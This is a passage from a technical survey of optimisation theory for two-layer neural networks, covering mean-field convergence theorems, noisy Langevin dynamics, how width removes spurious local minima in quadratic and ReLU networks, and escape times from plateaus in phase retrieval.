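The theorem requires the network to be homogeneous and the starting distribution of neurons to surround the origin. For example, doubling both a and w in a ReLU neuron multiplies its output aσ(w·x) by four, so the potential also grows with the square of the neuron's distance from the origin. The starting distribution surrounds the origin if every continuous path from a small sphere around the origin to a large one meets the distribution's support. A uniform distribution on a sphere satisfies this, but no finite set of neurons does.

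Under these conditions, if the flow converges in Wasserstein distance, its limit is a global minimum of F. (The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons must travel to turn one into the other.) For finite networks, the theorem implies that for any tolerance ε there is a width p₀ such that the loss of every wider network, started from a good enough sample of the same distribution, eventually falls to within ε of the minimum. The theorem does not give a value for p₀.

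For sigmoid neurons, which are homogeneous only in the output weight, Chizat and Bach proved a similar result when the output weights start at zero and the input weights cover the whole space. The gradient of the ordinary ReLU jumps at w = 0, where the flow is not well defined, so they replaced each weight θ by θ|θ| and fixed the signs of the outputs. The network can still represent the same functions. Both the sigmoid and ReLU results also need a technical assumption on the potential, described below, which they consider unimportant in practice but could not verify for the ReLU.

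### Why the flow cannot settle at a non-optimal point

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not a global minimum. In the limit, the gradient of the potential V is zero at every neuron. Homogeneity then implies that V is also zero at every neuron, because differentiating V(cu) = c²V(u) at c = 1 gives u·∇V(u) = 2V(u). Since the limit is not optimal, V must be negative somewhere else.

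The neurons pointing in directions where a unit-length neuron's potential is below some level −η form a cone. The technical assumption ensures that η can be chosen so that the potential has a non-zero slope along the edge of the cone. This slope pushes neurons inwards, so none can leave the cone. Neurons in the cone also move away from the origin, because the potential becomes more negative with distance. Once the distribution is close to its supposed limit, their lengths grow at least as fast as e^(ηt). If the cone contains any neurons, their contribution eventually becomes too large for the distribution to stay near the limit, which contradicts the assumption that it converges.

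It remains to show that the cone contains neurons. The starting distribution surrounds the origin, and the flow can stretch and bend it but cannot tear it or move it across the origin. Chizat and Bach used this to show that the distribution still surrounds the origin at every finite time, so every cone, including this one, contains neurons.

Growth makes up for the neurons' inability to jump. Suppose that in the two-example network a share q of the neurons point directly left, with a = ‖w‖ = 1. The network's prediction f on x₂ starts at q and follows df/dt = f(1 − f), the same logistic growth as near the saddle of the two-weight loss. The prediction reaches ½ after 4.6 units of time if one neuron in 100 points left, and after 13.8 units if one in a million does. Covering every direction guarantees that the network escapes, but there is still a plateau whose length grows with the logarithm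 of 1/q.

The share of random neurons that point close to a target direction shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. In 100 dimensions, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60° of the target direction, so a network with a million neurons probably has none there. If escape required a neuron that close, the theorem would apply only to networks of impractical size.

Chizat and Bach's experiments suggest that far fewer neurons are enough. With two-dimensional inputs and labels from a four-neuron ReLU network (the teacher), training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. With 100-dimensional inputs and a 20-neuron teacher, networks only slightly wider than the teacher reached the minimum, for both ReLU and sigmoid activations. Training only the output weights of fixed neurons is a convex problem, but it needs a number of neurons exponential in the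 dimension. In practice, therefore, it matters much more that neurons can turn towards useful directions than that they cover every direction. These experiments measured the final loss, not the time to reach it. Their targets also have a linear component, so they do not test a flat start.

### GELU, SiLU and attention layers

Many current networks use GELU or SiLU, smooth activations that resemble the ReLU for large positive and negative inputs but are not homogeneous. Petit and colleagues extended the proof to such networks in 2026. They define an escape region as a set of neurons along whose paths the potential remains below a fixed negative level as long as the distribution stays near the supposed limit. If every non-optimal distribution has such a region and the starting distribution gives positive probability to every region of weight space, the flow cannot converge to a non-optimal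 distribution. The starting weights may be Gaussian, as is common in practice, whereas the 2018 theorem required them to be bounded.

They construct escape regions for GELU and SiLU in two ways:

- The region can lie at very large weights, where the activation is almost homogeneous and both a and w grow exponentially. This construction requires inputs with a continuous distribution, so it does not directly cover a finite training set. It also needs a version of the 2018 technical assumption.
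- The region can surround a particular choice of input weights. For each w, consider the strength of the force that the potential exerts on the neuron's output weights. If this strength has a local maximum with strictly negative curvature in every direction, neurons near the maximum stay close to it while their output weights grow. This construction allows finite training sets, but the maximum must exist for every non-optimal distribution. Petit and colleagues assume this and do not derive it from properties of the learning task.

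The second construction also covers a single softmax attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. The attention heads take the place of neurons, and their number goes to infinity. Each head computes its attention scores from the product of a key matrix and a query matrix, and the theorem treats this product as a single trainable matrix. Real transformers train the two matrices separately. They also have many layers, normalisation and residual connections, which the theorem does not include.

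Petit and colleagues also corrected a step in the 2018 proof for bounded activations. The gradient of a sigmoid neuron shrinks as its weights grow, so even a small change in the potential could push a neuron with large weights out of the escape region. They added a condition that limits such changes at large weights, and showed that sigmoid and tanh networks satisfy it when the inputs have a continuous density that decays fast enough.

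### What the theorem leaves open

All these results assume that the flow converges. Proofs of convergence usually require that the flow stay in a compact set and that the gradient not become too small compared with the remaining loss. Chizat and Bach could not prove either condition in general. They consider it unexpected, almost adversarial, for a flow to stay in a compact set without converging, but they could not rule it out.

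The results also don't give a convergence rate or say how wide the network must be. *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) calls this lack of quantitative results the key remaining challenge, since nobody knows how many neurons the guarantee needs, even under suitable assumptions on the data. Rates are known for some special cases. Petit and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna, which shows that the error of a wide mean-field network with fixed output weights shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. The proof requires linearly independent training inputs, so the number of examples can't exceed the input dimension d.

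### How long a finite network follows the infinite one

If the infinitely wide network is known to reach a low loss by some time T, a finite network does the same as long as it stays close to the infinite one until then. The standard way to compare them gives each neuron two copies that start at the same point. One copy moves in the finite network and the other in the potential of the infinite network. The distance δ between them grows for two reasons. The finite network samples only p neurons, which causes an error of about 1/√p in its potential. And once the copies have separated, they experience different forces, which drive them apart at a rate of at most Kδ for some constant K. Together,

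dδ/dt ≤ Kδ + 1/√p,

so δ is at most of order e^(KT)/√p. In suitable units of time, the squared difference between the two networks' outputs is then at most of order exp(T)/p.

For a horizon of T = c log d, the factor exp(T) equals d^c, so the comparison requires a width of order d^c. The table shows the widths for d = 1,000 and a squared error of 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

| Horizon T | Value of T | Width |
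|---|---|---|
| log d | 6.9 | 100,000 |
| 2 log d | 13.8 | 100 million |
| √d | 31.6 | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| d | 1,000 | about 10⁴³⁶ |

Targets with information exponent 2 need a horizon of order log d, for which polynomial width is enough. Targets with a higher exponent can need a horizon that is a power of d, and the bound is useless for them. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) replace this bound with a polynomial one under additional conditions.

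The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that errors grow at the maximum rate throughout training. Near a saddle, though, errors do grow exponentially. In the two-weight example, the distance between two trajectories that start near each other on the line u = v grows like eᵗ while both are close to the origin. The instability that eventually moves a network off its plateau also amplifies the difference between a finite network and an infinite one.

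### Noise gives a rate but can take exponential time

Adding noise to the flow gives much stronger theorems. In mean-field Langevin dynamics, each neuron moves downhill on the potential plus an L2 penalty of strength λ, and receives independent Gaussian noise of strength τ. The noise spreads the neurons over the whole space, so the starting distribution no longer has to cover every direction. The dynamics minimise a free energy G(μ), which is the loss plus the penalty minus τ times the entropy of μ. G is still convex in μ, and the entropy term favours spread-out distributions.

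The rate comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, which plays the role of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality from the kernel proofs. Let ν be the distribution that the neurons would eventually reach if the potential stopped changing. The inequality with constant α states that the relative entropy of μ with respect to ν is at most 1/(2α) times their relative Fisher information, which measures how strongly the dynamics still push μ towards ν. If it holds with the same α throughout training, then

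G(μₜ) − G_min ≤ e^(−2ατt) (G(μ₀) − G_min).

If such an inequality holds uniformly, the difference between finite-width and infinite-width networks also stops growing with time, so the required width no longer includes the factor exp(T).

But α can be extremely small. If the potential without the penalty varies by at most B, a standard estimate gives α ≥ (λ/τ)e^(−B/τ). The guaranteed time to reduce the excess free energy by a constant factor is then proportional to e^(B/τ). With B = 1, this factor is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and about 490 million for τ = 0.05. It reflects the time a neuron needs to cross a barrier of height B by noise alone. Tsipory and colleagues avoid log-Sobolev inequalities for this reason.

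More noise would speed up convergence but raise the loss at the minimum of the free energy. In high dimension the noise has to be very weak. In 100 dimensions, only one direction in 20 million lies within 60° of a target direction, so holding neurons there requires a drop in potential of about τ ln(20 million), or 17τ. This factor grows in proportion to the dimension d, so τ has to shrink like 1/d, and the guaranteed convergence time grows exponentially with d. As Glasgow and colleagues put it, the log-Sobolev assumption transfers the exponential dependence from the width to the running time. The guaranteed time is an upper bound, and actual training may be much faster.

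### A rate without noise

In 2026, Chizat and colleagues proved a convergence rate for the noiseless flow of an infinitely wide ReLU network on the population loss. The inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the target is itself an infinitely wide network. They simplify the problem to even functions and neurons with positive output weights, and describe each network by its density of neurons over directions. Both the starting density and the target density must be positive in every direction and have enough derivatives. If the starting loss is below some threshold, then

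L(t) ≤ L(0) (1 + t/C)^(−(1 + 2(γ+1)/d)),

where γ is the number of derivatives of the starting density, which must be at least d/2. The target density needs one more. With the minimum smoothness, the loss falls slightly faster than 1/t². In 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is 500 derivatives. The theorem specifies neither the threshold nor the constant C, and both depend on the dimension.

The rate is polynomial rather than exponential because fine differences between two densities hardly affect the network's output and so produce little force on the neurons. In a simplified periodic model with the same smoothness as the ReLU problem, a difference of frequency k decays at a rate proportional to k^(−d). In ten dimensions, doubling the frequency makes the decay 1,024 times slower. The required derivatives limit how much of the difference between the densities can lie at high frequencies.

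The mean-field flow is simpler for a two-layer linear network because it depends on the distribution of neurons only through its matrix of second moments. Finite and infinite networks with the same initial second moments therefore follow the same path. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) gives an exponential convergence rate for these networks.

The restriction to a low starting loss may be necessary for the ReLU, since finite ReLU networks can have strict local minima that are not global. Even so, Chizat and colleagues observed convergence in all their ReLU experiments, in which an 800-neuron student learned from an 800-neuron teacher on two-dimensional inputs. The theorem describes the end of training, once the loss is low. It does not cover the initial plateau of phase retrieval, whose target has a single direction instead of a positive density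 over all directions.

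## Convergence because width removes bad local minima

The mean-field theorem guarantees a global minimum, but only for infinitely many neurons or for some unknown finite number. Other results concern the loss surface instead of the training path, and they often give an explicit width. Lee and colleagues showed that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle. So if every local minimum of the loss is global and every other stationary point is a strict saddle, gradient descent almost always reaches a global minimum when it converges.

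### Quadratic networks and the rank of a matrix

The argument is clearest for a network with square activations and fixed output weights:

f(x) = (1/p) [(w₁·x)² + … + (wₚ·x)²] = xᵀZx, where Z = (1/p)(w₁w₁ᵀ + … + wₚwₚᵀ).

The output depends on the neurons only through the d × d matrix Z and is linear in Z, so the squared loss is convex in Z for any data. Z is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank at most p. With p ≥ d neurons, the network can produce every positive semidefinite matrix. With fewer, it can produce only those of rank at most p, which do not form a convex set. For example, the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two.

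Gradient descent updates the neurons rather than Z, so convexity in Z does not by itself guarantee that it reaches a global minimum. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. Adding a small amount of uuᵀ to Z changes the loss in proportion to uᵀGu, which is the analogue of the mean-field potential. At a stationary point, Gwᵢ = 0 for every neuron. If G also has no negative eigenvalue, convexity implies that the point is a global minimum.

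Now suppose that uᵀGu is negative for some u. If the neurons are linearly dependent, there are numbers v₁, …, vₚ, not all zero, with v₁w₁ + … + vₚwₚ = 0. Moving each neuron from wᵢ to wᵢ + εvᵢu changes Z by a positive multiple of ε²uuᵀ, because the terms of order ε cancel. The loss therefore falls for small ε, so the point was not a local minimum. More than d neurons are always dependent. If there are exactly d neurons and they are independent, they span the whole space, so Gwᵢ = 0 for every i implies G = 0, which contradicts uᵀGu being negative. A width of at least d therefore removes all bad local minima, whatever the examples and labels. Du and Lee published a result of this kind in 2018.

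In this argument, one linear dependence among the neurons is enough to reach every direction, whereas the mean-field proof needs neurons in every direction.

### A minimum that becomes a saddle

Take the target y = 2x₁² + x₂² with standard Gaussian inputs, and let the network sum its neurons' outputs instead of averaging them. The population loss is

L = ‖Z − Z⋆‖² + ½ (tr(Z − Z⋆))²,

where Z⋆ is the target's matrix, with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

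The best single neuron is w = (1.53, 0), with a loss of 4/3. Its output is 2.33x₁², which overshoots the target's first term to make up for part of the second. Tilting the neuron to (1.53, ε) changes the loss to 4/3 + 2ε², up to higher powers of ε, so (1.53, 0) is a local minimum. The tilt adds the missing x₂² term, which lowers the loss by (8/3)ε², but it also adds an x₁x₂ term that the target lacks, which raises the loss by (14/3)ε².

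A network with two neurons can avoid this increase in loss. Two neurons at (1.08, 0) together give the same output as the single neuron. If they tilt in opposite directions, to (1.08, ε/√2) and (1.08, −ε/√2), their x₁x₂ terms cancel and the loss becomes 4/3 − (8/3)ε², so the minimum is now a saddle.

The one-neuron network also has a stationary point along the other axis, at (0, 1.29), where the loss is 16/3. A tilt of ε lowers the loss by 2ε², so this point is a saddle even at width one. The one-neuron network's only minima are its global minima.

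### As many neurons as the teacher

This holds for quadratic teachers of any size. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization on the Training*, studied gradient flow on the population loss, with Gaussian inputs and a teacher of p⋆ ≤ d quadratic neurons. They proved that the flow converges with probability one from a random start. If p ≥ p⋆, the student recovers the teacher's matrix exactly, which they call strong recovery. If p < p⋆ and the teacher's eigenvalues are distinct, the student keeps the p largest and raises each by the sum of the missing ones divided by p + 2. In the example, this raises 2 by 1/3, to 2.33.

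Earlier convergence proofs for this problem, including one by Sarao Mannelli and others in 2020, required p ≥ d. For 1,000 inputs and a teacher with 50 neurons, the new result lowers the required width from 1,000 to 50. This is the smallest possible width, since a matrix of rank 49 cannot equal one of rank 50. This loss has no bad local minima at any width, and extra neurons help only by lowering the global minimum until it reaches zero.

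Martin and colleagues also studied a limit in which p, p⋆ and d grow in proportion, with orthonormal teacher and starting weights. They measured the overlap between the two matrices, which is 1 for perfect recovery. With p = 0.1d and p⋆ = 0.4d, the overlap rises from 0.2 at the start to 0.5, the largest value possible with so few neurons.

The end of training is slower when the student is wider than the teacher. At p = p⋆ < d the loss falls exponentially, but for p > p⋆ the guaranteed rate is only 1/t², and simulations suggest that this rate is tight. The slowdown occurs because the surplus neurons have to shrink to zero. A surplus neuron of length ε contributes ε² to Z and about ε⁴ to the loss, so the gradient with respect to that neuron is of order ε³ and shrinks much faster than ε. The squared gradient is then of order ε⁶ while the loss is of order ε⁴, which violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz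 inequality near the minimum.

### Fitting a finite set of examples

A network can reach zero training loss without matching the teacher. In *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019) applied the landscape argument to pure memorisation. Their network has 2d + 2 quadratic neurons, where d is the input dimension, half with output weight +1 and half with −1. For up to d(d+1)/2 inputs in general position and any labels, every local minimum has zero training loss. When d = 1,000, 2,002 neurons can fit 500,500 examples, whereas most kernel proofs for a fixed input dimension require more neurons than examples.

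The proof uses the rank argument twice. Each half has d + 1 neurons, so the neurons of each sign are linearly dependent. The network can therefore add a small multiple of (u·x)² to its output or subtract one, for any u. At a local minimum neither change may lower the loss, which is possible only if the matrix

M = (1/n)(r₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + rₙxₙxₙᵀ)

is zero, where rⱼ is the error on example j. For inputs in general position the matrices xⱼxⱼᵀ are linearly independent, so every error must be zero. For larger training sets, Ge and colleagues put a layer of random, untrained neurons in front and showed that a width of order √n is enough if n is at most a fixed power of d.

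Recovering the teacher from examples is a harder requirement. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, derived how many examples it takes when both widths grow in proportion to d and the sample size grows in proportion to d². For noiseless labels and an L2 penalty that shrinks to zero, they obtained an exact threshold. If the student and teacher have the same width p⋆ ≤ d, it is

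n = p⋆d − p⋆²/2,

which is the number of free parameters in a positive semidefinite matrix of rank p⋆. For training without any penalty they conjecture a slightly different threshold. The table evaluates both formulas for d = 1,000 and a teacher with 300 neurons.

| Student width | Examples needed, vanishing penalty | Examples needed, no penalty (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 255,000 | 255,000 |
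| 400 | 318,000 | 320,000 |
| 540 | 327,000 | 374,000 |
| 650 or more | 327,000 | 378,000 |

Extra neurons raise the number of examples needed, because more matrices fit the same data. The increase stops because the solution with the smallest penalty has limited rank, so further neurons go unused. In this example, its rank is about 540 at the threshold. Gradient flow therefore reaches the global minimum of the penalised training loss over all positive semidefinite matrices at a width of about 540, while the general rank argument gives a width of 1,000.

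With a fixed penalty, width can also speed up convergence late in training. In the limit of large d, the squared distance to the final matrix shrinks like 1/t³ above this critical width, but only like 1/t below it.

These results come from methods of statistical physics and are not fully proved. Martin and colleagues replaced the matrices xxᵀ with Gaussian matrices with the same covariance, and assumed that the dynamics settle into a simple long-run form. Their simulations match the predictions closely over a wide range of settings. The conjecture for training without a penalty is supported only by simulations.

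### Phase retrieval from diffraction patterns

In phase retrieval the teacher has one neuron, and on the population loss a single student neuron is enough. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one neuron also suffices with about d log d Gaussian measurements. With only about d measurements, the one-neuron surface appears to be unfavourable. A width of order log d makes it benign, meaning that every local minimum is global, so a little extra width can replace a logarithmic factor in the number of measurements.

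Cai and colleagues extended this kind of result to coded diffraction patterns, a model of imaging in which a detector records only the intensity of diffracted light. A random mask modulates an unknown signal with d entries, and the detector records the squared magnitudes of the d Fourier coefficients. Measurements from the same mask depend on one another, so the usual proofs for Gaussian data do not apply. Cai and colleagues proved that, with on the order of log d masks and no noise, a width of order log⁵(2d) ensures with high probability that every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle.

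At a point with zero gradient and no negative curvature, the average squared measurement error is bounded above and below. Because no direction curves downward, the error is at most of order log(2d)/(p + 2) times ‖Z − Z⋆‖², and this factor shrinks as the width p grows. The measurements also ensure that the error is at least of order 1/log⁴(2d) times ‖Z − Z⋆‖². Once p exceeds a constant times log⁵(2d), both bounds can hold only if Z = Z⋆.

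The fifth power is large in practice. With the constant set to 1 and natural logarithms, log⁵(2d) is about 25,000 for d = 1,000, far more than the d neurons needed for the general rank argument. It falls below d only for signals with more than about 500,000 entries, such as an image with a million pixels, for which it is about 640,000. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the logarithms are necessary and whether a single neuron would be enough.

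### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

A ReLU network's output is not a linear function of one d × d matrix, and its loss can have spurious minima, which are local minima that are not global. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found them in a simple setting. The teacher is a sum of p⋆ ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length one, the student is a sum of p ReLU neurons, and the loss is the population loss for Gaussian inputs. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of p⋆ and p up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious minimum.

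| Teacher neurons | Same width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

When the student has as many neurons as the teacher, the share reaches 94 per cent at 20 neurons. With one extra neuron, it is still 49.1 per cent for a teacher with 19 neurons, so one extra neuron helps less as the teacher grows. The experiments do not show whether two extra neurons remain enough for teachers with more than 20.

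Safran and Shamir checked by computer, with guaranteed precision, that at these endpoints the gradient was nearly zero, the curvature was positive in every direction and the loss was well above zero. Together with a bound on the third derivatives, this proves that a spurious local minimum lies very close to each endpoint. The minima persist in any higher input dimension, and in high dimension almost all random teacher networks of these sizes have them.

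In the six-neuron case, five student neurons each lie close to a different teacher neuron but have a component of 0.31 along the sixth. The remaining student neuron has a component of −0.60 along the sixth teacher neuron, so it points away from the one it should match. The other five already partly fit that teacher neuron, and turning the remaining student neuron around would at first raise the loss.

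Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explained why an extra neuron helps. They proved that at any spurious minimum with p ≤ p⋆ neurons whose lengths add up to at most p⋆, some neuron w can be split into αw and (1 − α)w to give a saddle for every α between 0 and 1. The mechanism is the same as in the quadratic example. Moving a single neuron by δ changes its output in proportion to δ, which adds a positive term of order ‖δ‖² to the loss. If one half moves by δ and the other by −δ, these changes cancel, and any negative curvature that the term had masked gives a direction in which the loss decreases.

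They could not prove the condition on the lengths for all minima, so they tested it with 500 runs of gradient descent for each size from 6 to 100 neurons. Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, and splitting any neuron in these minima produced a saddle.

The theorem covers only points that come from splitting a neuron at a narrower network's minimum. A wider network can also have new spurious minima, and Safran and Shamir's counts with one extra neuron show that this sometimes happens. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that, for several infinite families of symmetric minima, adding two neurons turns the minima into saddles without creating new spurious ones. It also proves that one extra neuron is enough for the family whose weight matrix stays the same whenever the neurons and input coordinates are reordered in the same way.

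Extra neurons also change the loss surface near the global minima. At matching width, Safran and colleagues proved that the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum, with curvature of at least 0.09 in every direction. With any extra neurons, the loss is not convex there, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality fails, as it does for the quadratic network. Safran and colleagues still found positive curvature towards the minimum from most directions. The kernel proofs avoid this problem because they use a finite training set and enough weights to keep the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue positive.

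### Saddles remain

A benign landscape does not by itself bound the training time. Cai and colleagues note that their theorem gives no iteration count. Martin and colleagues give rates for the population loss, but these describe late training, and the constants in them can be large enough to allow for an earlier plateau of any length.

Ge and colleagues do bound the number of steps, for a version of gradient descent with random perturbations and a small penalty. They showed that the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least as large in magnitude as every eigenvalue of M, so a large error guarantees a direction in which the loss curves steeply downward. The bound is polynomial, but it contains the factor (nd)^(5/2), which is about 6 × 10²¹ for 500,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, and the fourth power of a logarithm that grows with d.

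The target 2x₁² + x₂² gives an example of a plateau on a loss surface without bad minima. Near the saddle at (0, 1.29), the neuron's first component grows like e^(4t) under gradient flow. It takes about 1.7 units of time to reach order one from 0.001, and 3.5 from 0.000001. With two neurons that share the output and tilt in opposite directions, the growth rate rises from 4 to 10.7, and the times fall to 0.6 and 1.3. The second neuron speeds up the escape, but starting 1,000 times closer to the saddle still roughly doubles the escape time. In phase retrieval, where even one neuron has no bad minima on the population loss, the time to leave the first plateau also grows with log d at every width.

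## Escape from the first plateau takes log d time at every width

In phase retrieval, width shortens the plateau only by a constant factor. The calculations that show this use a method from Saad and Solla's 1995 paper *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, which uses a few overlaps to describe how an entire network trains.

### Plateaus in the equations for overlaps

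Saad and Solla studied one-pass SGD on a student with p neurons that learns from a teacher with p⋆ neurons. Both networks sum the outputs of their neurons, and the activation is the S-shaped function erf(t/√2). For Gaussian inputs, the population loss depends on the weights only through the inner products of the student's and teacher's weight vectors. If both networks have three neurons, training changes nine products between student and teacher vectors and six among the student vectors, counting squared lengths. The number of products does not depend on the input dimension d. When d is large, random fluctuations in the products become negligible, and the products follow ordinary differential equations in which time is n/d, the number of examples per input dimension.

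For three student neurons and three teacher neurons, the solution has a long plateau where all three student weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, along the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. Each student weight vector has an inner product of about 0.26 with every teacher weight vector. For small learning rates, the loss on the plateau is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero. By then the student has learned what the teacher's neurons have in common but not how they differ. In phase retrieval, the plateau comes earlier, before the student has learned anything about the teacher's direction.

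The network leaves both kinds of plateau in the same way. The symmetric state is unstable, so if a student neuron is slightly closer to one teacher neuron than to the others, the difference grows exponentially. With a learning rate of η/d, Saad and Solla found that it grows by a factor of e every τ/η examples per input dimension, where τ is about 21.7 for three neurons and roughly 2πp for many. For three neurons and η = 0.1, this is about 217 examples per dimension, so a difference of 10⁻¹² takes about 6,000 examples per dimension to reach order one, and a difference of 10⁻³ takes about 1,500. Saad and Solla started their equations from overlaps below 10⁻¹².

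Saad and Solla stated only that the initial asymmetry and the learning rate control the plateau's length. The logarithm follows from the exponential growth, and *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) attributes its explicit form to later analyses of the same equations. Numerical experiments in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) also relate the plateau's length to the logarithm of the variance of the initial student–teacher overlaps. Since random overlaps are about 1/√d in size, the length of a plateau of this kind grows with log d.

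### The escape time of one neuron

Arnaboldi and colleagues applied the method to phase retrieval, where the label is (w⋆·x)² plus noise of variance Δ. If the student is a single neuron of length one, the overlap m is the only quantity left to follow. Let s = w·x and t = w⋆·x. These are standard Gaussian variables with correlation m, so E[s⁴] = E[t⁴] = 3 and E[s²t²] = 1 + 2m². The loss without the noise is therefore

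½E[(s² − t²)²] = ½(3 + 3 − 2(1 + 2m²)) = 2(1 − m²).

Tilting w by a small angle θ from m = 0 towards w⋆ lowers the loss by 2θ², so the Hessian's one negative eigenvalue there is −4. Gradient flow on the sphere gives

dm/dt = 4m(1 − m²).

While m is small, it grows like e^(4t), so m² grows like e^(8t). A random start has m² = 1/d on average, and the loss has fallen by a fraction T once m² reaches T + (1 − T)/d. This takes

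t = ⅛ ln(Td + 1 − T).

The loss takes time 0.58 to fall by 10 per cent when d = 1,000, and 1.44 when d = 1,000,000. With the larger d, it has fallen by only about 0.03 per cent halfway through that time.

### From time to examples

With a learning rate of γ/d, one unit of time takes d/γ examples, so a time of order log d corresponds to d log d examples. A larger γ makes each example count for more, but γ has an upper limit. Each step moves w mainly along the random input x, which is nearly perpendicular to both w and w⋆. This sideways movement makes w longer, and rescaling w to length one then shrinks m. The pull towards w⋆ is proportional to γ, while the shrinkage is proportional to γ². Together they change the growth rate of m near zero from 4 to

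4 − 2γ(12 + Δ).

The number 12 is the average of (s² − t²)²s² at m = 0. It measures how large the steps are when the labels are free of noise. If γ exceeds 2/(12 + Δ), m shrinks instead of growing, and the neuron never leaves the plateau. The fastest growth per example occurs at half this limit, γ = 1/(12 + Δ), where the growth rate per unit of time is 2. The escape then takes

n = ¼(12 + Δ) d ln(Td + 1 − T)

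examples. Without label noise, a 10 per cent drop in the loss takes about 13,800 examples for d = 1,000 and 34.5 million for d = 1,000,000. The number of examples per input dimension rises from 13.8 to 34.5.

This formula uses the average initial value of m². Averaging the escape times instead gives a higher figure, because runs that start with m very close to zero take especially long to escape. For one neuron without label noise, this adds about 3.8 examples per dimension for any large d and raises the count for d = 1,000 to about 17,700. Both averages give the order d log d, which Ben Arous and colleagues had already proved for a single neuron.

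### Sampling noise

The differential equation leaves out the randomness of individual examples, which might push m away from zero and speed up the escape. To test this, Arnaboldi and colleagues added random fluctuations to the equation and compared it with SGD runs in 3,000 dimensions. The fluctuations explained the differences between runs from the same starting point, but they hardly changed the escape time.

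The fluctuations are too small to replace the exponential growth. Each example shifts m randomly by an amount of order 1/d, so the shifts from d examples add up to about √d · 1/d = 1/√d, the same size as the initial overlap. At the best learning rate for noiseless labels, the equation with fluctuations implies that they have the same effect as doubling the initial m² from 1/d to 2/d. This subtracts ln 2, or 0.7, from a logarithm that equals 4.6 for d = 1,000 and 11.5 for d = 1,000,000.

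If the neuron starts at exactly m = 0, the equation without fluctuations predicts that it stays there forever. The neuron escapes only because of noise, which first has to produce an overlap of about 1/√d. That overlap then has to grow, so escape still takes time of order log d.

### What additional neurons change

Now let the student average the outputs of p neurons of length one, with output weights fixed at 1. Write mⱼ for the overlap of neuron j with w⋆, and qⱼₗ for the overlap between neurons j and l. The loss without label noise is

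L = 1 + 1/p + (1/p²) Σ qⱼₗ² − (2/p) Σ mⱼ²,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different neurons. At a random start the overlaps are tiny, and the loss is close to 1 + 1/p. It is therefore 2 for one neuron and 1 for very many. Averaging many neurons removes the fluctuations in the student's own output, so a wide student predicts nearly the same value for every input.

As in the mean-field equation, let each neuron's velocity be −p times its gradient. The last term of the loss then pulls neuron j towards w⋆ with velocity 4mⱼw⋆. This velocity does not depend on p or on any other neuron's overlap, so near the plateau each mⱼ grows like e^(4t), as it does for a single neuron. The student neurons affect one another only through the qⱼₗ, which shrink, and through effects of third order in the overlaps. Having many neurons does not speed up the escape because each has to amplify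 its own tiny overlap at the same rate.

For a constant learning rate of γ/d, the escape time of Arnaboldi and colleagues at width p is

t = ln[(Td + 1 − T)(p + 1)/(2p)] / (8[1 − (γ/p)(1 + 1/p + 4/p² + Δ/2)]).

The factor Td + 1 − T is unchanged and reflects the growth of m² from 1/d. The factor (p + 1)/(2p) is the height of the plateau relative to that of a single neuron. It falls from 1 towards ½ as p grows, because a wider network starts with a lower loss and a 10 per cent drop is therefore smaller in absolute terms. This reduces the numerator by at most ln 2. In the denominator, 8 is the growth rate of m² in the limit of small steps, and the bracket accounts for the slowdown from larger steps. One unit of time now corresponds to pd/γ examples.

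Width helps mainly through that bracket. Part of the benefit is only a matter of units, since γ has to grow in proportion to p to cancel the factor 1/p in each neuron's gradient. But without label noise, the expression in the inner brackets also falls, from 6 for one neuron to 1 for very many. With a single neuron, the error is largest when the neuron responds strongly, which makes its steps large and erratic. A wide network's output is nearly constant across inputs, so only the teacher's output makes the error fluctuate, and the average of the squared error times s² falls from 12 to 2. Each neuron can therefore move up to six times as far per example before sideways movement cancels its progress.

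At the best learning rate, the number of examples is

n = ¼(2 + Δ + 2/p + 8/p²) d ln[(Td + 1 − T)(p + 1)/(2p)].

The table evaluates this formula for a 10 per cent drop in the loss without label noise.

| Neurons | Best γ/p | Examples, d = 1,000 | Examples, d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 13,800 | 34.5 million |
| 2 | 0.20 | 5,410 | 14.0 million |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2,790 | 7.5 million |
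| 10 | 0.44 | 2,290 | 6.2 million |
| 100 | 0.49 | 1,990 | 5.5 million |
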